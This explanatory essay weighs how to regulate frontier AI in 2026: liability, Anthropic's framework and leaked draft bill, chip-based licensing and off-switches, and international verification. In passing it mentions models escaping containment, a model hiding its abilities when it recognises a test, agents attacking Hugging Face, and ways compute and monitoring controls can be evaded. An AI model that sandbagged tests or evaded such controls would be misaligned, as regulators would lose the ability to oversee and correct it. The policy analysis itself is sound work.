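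But a developer has a reason to choose the least demanding regulator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment should help, but evaluators that cannot win clients have less reason to compete on price or quality. Catastrophes are also rare, so an evaluator that had become too lenient about them could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster and the government noticed.

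#### Liability and insurance

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, prefers product liability to an approval system. He would let people release models freely and make them pay for any harm the models cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU has already chosen strict liability, with new rules starting on 9 December 2026. Strict liability means an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless, but the EU rules still require them to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

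Liability doesn't require an agency to predict which models are dangerous, and it gives a company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. It works much less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage and its developer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions, even if spending $500 million would remove the risk and prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

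Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the law required cover for $50 billion, an insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $500 million a year. A developer that could remove the risk for less would save money by doing so. But the insurer has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It may exclude catastrophes, or refuse cover altogether and so in effect block the model.

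Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes dealing with uninsurable harms by letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay something for risking a catastrophe, even though none happened. Courts would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, which is hard if the company controls most of the evidence.

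Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, but not strict liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts it is enough on its own. Anthropic's fault-based standard is easier on developers than the EU's, since a careful company whose model does harm might owe nothing. But a public safety standard would help courts decide what reasonable care is.

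#### Using the laws that already exist

The last approach needs no new statute. Dickinson and Frazier expect courts to adapt older law to AI, and agencies can already act against fraud, discrimination and some exports. Governments can also use existing law quickly. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export order against Anthropic dealt with foreign nationals' access to two frontier models and cited only undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

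That order came much faster than any AI statute could have. But export law controls who gets a technology, not how safe it is, so it offered little protection if the same model was dangerous when Americans used it. The government also did not have to define the danger or explain how the company could remove it.

### Whether Anthropic is writing rules for its own benefit

Sacks called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses are now building.

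The first part of this argument is right, because fixed costs burden smaller companies more, as they do when state laws differ. Anthropic is also a market leader, and Karpf noted in September that it had just posted two profitable quarters in a row. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the company. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

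The second part of Sacks's argument is weaker. A start-up that customises a small model would fall below both the compute and financial thresholds in the June framework, and the November outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The companies with most reason to complain are those just above the thresholds, such as a developer that has recently passed $500 million in revenue and hopes to catch up with Anthropic.

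The framework does not specify whether a business that modifies somebody else's large model has "developed" a model that needed more than 10^25 FLOP. A bank that spent over $1 billion a year on AI and customised a model with public weights might be covered, even if it did only a tiny part of the training. A sentence in the statute could fix this, for example by counting only the compute that each business itself used.

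Exempting small companies could also leave some dangerous models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both these advocates and Sacks, because a lower threshold would cover more dangerous models but also burden more harmless companies.

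In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the November proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But parts of the industry were more receptive. OpenAI had called for shared limits, and the head of Microsoft's AI division said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Support from rivals suggests that the plan would not help Anthropic alone, but it only weakly answers Sacks, because large companies can benefit together from keeping out new ones.

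#### The leaked draft bill

Better evidence for the charge appeared on 16 October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was weaker than the June framework in several respects, although an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

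| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators that meet published standards, perhaps with a licence | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| When government can block a model | After a finding of significant catastrophic risk, or if the evaluation was missing or inadequate | If there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
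| Who orders the block | An agency or a court, as legislators choose | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden |

The word "imminent" could make the blocking power very hard to use. In the pathogen example, the evaluator might estimate a 5% chance that someone would use the model to kill 10,000 people within the next two years. That is 500 expected deaths, ten times the draft's figure, but a judge might reasonably decide that the harm was not imminent.

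Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes other obstacles to blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to the court, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to either. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

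Evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

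Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after publishing a discussion draft in June. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it has standards and licences for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would have preempted more, also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim considers its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

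Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a company may circulate a bill that falls short of its ideal, but he thought that offering this one as a template showed Anthropic would settle for a compromise he finds unacceptable. Cimino also conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

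Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules so heavy that only the largest companies could comply. The draft does not fit that accusation very well, because its critics thought it would bind Anthropic too lightly, though both complaints could be true of different provisions. Hashim and Mowshowitz suspect that Anthropic was also motivated by fear of the government. After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge to be able to check any official who could switch off its models.

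### Too few evaluators and unclear definitions

Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. METR placed six people inside Anthropic in October. If ten frontier developers each needed a team that size, they would need 60 evaluators, plus specialists in biology or computer security to test particular risks.

Rules on independence would make the shortage of good evaluators worse. Anthropic suggests that evaluators disclose shares in AI companies and perhaps wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. These are sensible precautions, but many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. Under the framework, using an unqualified evaluator is a violation that could stop a company from releasing further models. With too few good evaluators, an agency would have to either accept poor evaluations or punish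 companies for a shortage they did not cause. Public or pooled funding would help in the long run, but training experts takes time.

Automated AI research is especially hard to define. An engineer might ask a new model to fix a bug in the software that prepares training data. The next model will be slightly better as a result, but few people would call this recursive self-improvement. At the other extreme, thousands of copies of a model might design and run experiments with hardly any supervision. Regulators who impose a waiting period have to decide at what point between these two cases it applies.

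Anthropic's exemption for safety research creates another difficulty, because a method for understanding a model's mistakes may also show how to make the model more capable. A company could also try to avoid triggering the waiting period by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. A legislature could measure each model's improvement from the last one that went through a full waiting period, so that small gains would add up. Evaluators inside the company, unlike outsiders, could then check its records of how staff used each model.

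### Thresholds that age

Thresholds based on compute become less accurate as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP to produce this year, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. It will take 10^25 next year, which is Anthropic's threshold, and about 3 × 10^24 the year after, when the law would not cover a company that used only that much compute to train such a model. Anthropic proposes that the agency review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually work better.

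Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Unlike compute, loss measures the result of training, so it accounts for better training methods. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, though a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. An agency would probably be safer using several measures,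 any one of which would be enough to trigger a closer look.

### Constitutional limits

In the United States, a developer might argue that requiring a licence to release a model violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not make a mathematician obtain a licence before publishing encryption code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. A rule on training would probably be easier to defend than one on publishing weights, because training a model in a data centre looks more like operating dangerous machinery than expressing an idea.

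*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how to write a licensing law that might survive in court. The Supreme Court held that a censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case, and could hold back a film only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's option of a temporary block that lapses unless a court upholds it is quite similar. Legislators would also need to define the risks precisely. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a judge might interpret a phrase such as "significant risk" much more narrowly than the agency would.

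### Political misuse of the power to block

A government that can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block the model of a company it dislikes. It might demand that a chatbot stop criticising the president, or delay one developer's release until a friendlier competitor catches up. The threat alone might be enough to make a developer comply, since a month without sales could cost the hypothetical company up to $4.2 billion.

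Amodei acknowledged this danger in June and wanted to confine the power to four risks. The framework adds that the agency should treat equally capable models alike and not favour or penalize a developer on unrelated grounds. Publishing evaluations would help enforce this. If the agency blocked one company's model and ignored a worse finding about another's, the first company could show both reports to a judge.

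These safeguards also slow the agency down when the danger is real, because a court that can stop a vindictive official may also delay a justified order. The temporary block is a reasonable compromise. If it lasted 30 days, a wrongly accused company would lose at most a month's sales, and a dangerous model would be off the market while the judge considered the evidence. An official could still misuse it by issuing repeated blocks, so the law would have to forbid a second block on the same evidence.

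An official can also show favouritism by not acting against a company. A blocked company can appeal, but the people a dangerous model puts at risk usually have no similar way to challenge an agency that ignores an evaluator's warning. Legislators could require the agency to publish its reasons within a fixed time whenever it declines to act on a finding of significant risk, and could let a state's attorney general ask a court to review those reasons.

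## Enforcement through chips and international agreements

In 1998, American officials objected that strict rules on derivatives would only drive the activity abroad. An agency that can block dangerous AI models in its own country still faces the same objection, mainly over limits on training, which a company can avoid by training its models elsewhere. The country that set the limit might still be harmed, because a model that escapes from a foreign data centre can attack computers anywhere.

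To answer the objection, governments would have to know who is training large models, check what those developers do, and penalize any that break the rules. They would need to do this in every country where such training is possible. Most proposals start with computing power.

### Why computing power

Software and data can cross a border in seconds, but a large training run needs a building full of chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a developer needs about 32,000 chips to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that the largest run possible by 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses.

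Very few companies can make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, according to Belfield, whereas each of the goods that countries control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has six to 59 manufacturers. Regulators could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power, and accepts that the case would be much weaker otherwise.

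### A chip that needs a licence

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which would monitor all data going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip.

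Governments could use these devices to require a licence for very large training runs:

1. Whenever a chip produces an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt showing how much computation went into it.
2. As the chips combine their results, the processors add up the receipts.
3. If the next step would take the total past the legal limit, each processor looks for a valid licence, which is a file that the licensing authority has signed with a secret cryptographic key.
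4. If there is no valid licence, the processor blocks the step.
5. The licence expires after a fixed time, and the developer has to apply for another, perhaps after an audit.

The authority can punish a developer by not renewing the licences for its chips. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A chip's owner could block a shutdown signal, but blocking messages to a licensed chip also blocks the renewal it needs to keep running.

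A shorter licence limits how much of a run a developer can complete after breaking the rules. In the example above, a developer that broke the rules on the first day could still finish the whole run within a 90-day licence, but only about 8% of it within a seven-day licence. With such short licences, however, a technical fault at the authority could quickly halt legitimate work. The authority could instead approve each large run separately.

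Only parts of this system existed when Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025. Some chips could already encrypt their work and prove facts about their own security to other devices. Researchers had also built a prototype that let a tester evaluate a model without seeing the model itself, and without the developer seeing the test questions. But the security features on AI chips did not yet cover jobs that ran on several chips at once, as every large training run does. Methods for counting operations across thousands of chips existed only as designs, as did an enclosure that could resist tampering by a government's engineers.

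Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work but thought it could take several years to develop. They expected early versions to rely partly on locks, seals and security cameras. Chips already in use have no such enclosure, so they would also need some protection of this kind.

### Who controls the off-switch

If chips needed a licence for all their work, whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments share this power. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe run and a 10% chance of wrongly licensing a dangerous one:

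| Signatures needed | Chance of blocking a safe run | Chance of licensing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring a majority looks like the best compromise. But real governments do not decide independently, and three allies could agree to shut out a rival.

Petrie and colleagues offer two further protections. Chips without a licence could still work in small groups or run models that the authorities had approved as safe. These basic permissions would be hard to change later, so a loophole in them might be permanent. Alternatively, the devices could report what the chips had done without blocking anything. That would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, but they would need another way to punish violations.

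### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Belfield's design has three layers. In the first, each country adopts rules that apply above a compute threshold. Developers notify their government before a large training run and might eventually need its approval. Data centres report how customers use their chips, and cloud companies report large jobs for foreign customers, since a developer can rent chips abroad without relocating staff. Auditors could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to solve one in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run.

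The second layer is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The new agency would check that national systems work and help spread the benefits of AI. In the third layer, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would carry out random audits.

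The chip agreement addresses the objection that developers would relocate, because they would have trouble getting chips in a country outside the system. That difficulty would also give governments a reason to join.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, which nobody can copy, but a thief can copy a trained model and send it abroad. States can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb. The nuclear system took decades to build, and Belfield thinks the AI institutions might take that long too.

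Refusing to sell chips is also a weak threat against a country that can make its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

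The United States has not yet used access to chips in the way Belfield proposes. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased some controls, including those on the H200, as relations improved, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened US controls again. Neither change appears to have depended on how safely Chinese companies train their models.

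Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to work out when countries would keep an agreement of this kind. They found that it should hold if cheating gives a country at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power.

As a rough calculation, suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a country, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. With a 75% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement. If slow inspections raised the chance of winning to 95%, cheating would be worth 1.28. If the chance of winning stayed at 75% but the country's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, cheating would be worth only 0.79. An agreement therefore depends on leaders'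 beliefs about the danger as well as on good inspections.

### Checking research as well as chips

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it already has, so some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence would restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with restrictions on research, but does not decide which research they should cover. Scher also helped draft a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

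Known companies would be the easiest to check. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure the company had submitted all its code and had not tricked the system.

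Small experiments would be the easiest to hide. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these methods took fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight chips would do that much computation in under four days at the speed assumed earlier. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

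A secret project would probably have more trouble later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need far more chips. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, few enough for interviews and intelligence agencies to be of some use. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and they are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

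Scher lists 28 mechanisms, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and lie detectors, as a starting point for further work. Some are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

The precedents are not entirely encouraging either. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Many democracies would also resist searching researchers' computers and monitoring their work devices, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

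### Ways around the controls

More efficient algorithms would gradually weaken controls on chips, just as they would weaken compute thresholds. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 400 in four years. Inspectors would then be looking for a large room instead of a huge industrial site. Controls on chips are therefore better at delaying a technology than at stopping it permanently.

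Developers can also use more computing power after training, since a model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one model might take only 10^24 in another that does more work on each question. The second model would fall well below both the European and Californian thresholds.

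Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models while people are using them, such as checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology. A second reviewer rated seven of the 20 and gave five the same rating as Ansari. But the technology works mainly when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found no method that was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself.

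Smuggling is another way around the controls. A registry and random audits could reveal that chips were missing, but not where they had gone. Petrie and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could make it hard to divert 32,000 chips unnoticed, but someone who needs only eight could use older chips that lack the feature. Renting chips abroad avoids the need to smuggle them. The American restrictions of November 2026 also covered foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

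Openly released models are probably the hardest problem, because anyone can run published weights on chips that need no licence. Devices like those Petrie and colleagues propose could keep a new model's weights encrypted, so that only approved chips could run it, but they couldn't restrict models that are already public or were trained on other hardware.

Governments would also have trouble agreeing on a rule for open models. At a conference in July 2026, China launched an international AI organisation with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at the conference. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that even Anthropic, which warns that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, says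 it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

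The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. The companies therefore want a neutral system, backed by government, that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules.

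This is what one would expect from companies in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. But signing the letter committed nobody to anything, and the letter left open who would decide when to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signatories disagree with one another. The letter is therefore better evidence that people inside the companies are worried than that the companies would accept a particular limit.

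In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This is a concession from people who wrote some of America's few binding rules on frontier models.

### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a joint limit. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Six days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls by Amodei and other executives for a slowdown. A spokesperson replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt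 process of global AI governance* (2026).

The two governments have agreed on smaller steps. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they decided at a September summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two sides would also exchange methods for testing models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

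Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he did not explain how either side would check this. He also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

Chinese experts have been no keener on a slowdown. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." Gao does not speak for the government, but his view is close to the foreign ministry's.

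Americans also disagree about how much to seek from the talks. Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, wants safety agreements that constrain China's AI development in exchange for modest constraints on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions that this would turn talks about reducing risk into an arms control negotiation.

An incident channel requires little trust, because each government decides what to report. A joint limit requires much more, and the chips that could verify it without exposing either side's secrets do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues note that governments could introduce on-site inspections and rewards for whistleblowers sooner, and that these measures might be enough if the main countries trusted each other. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
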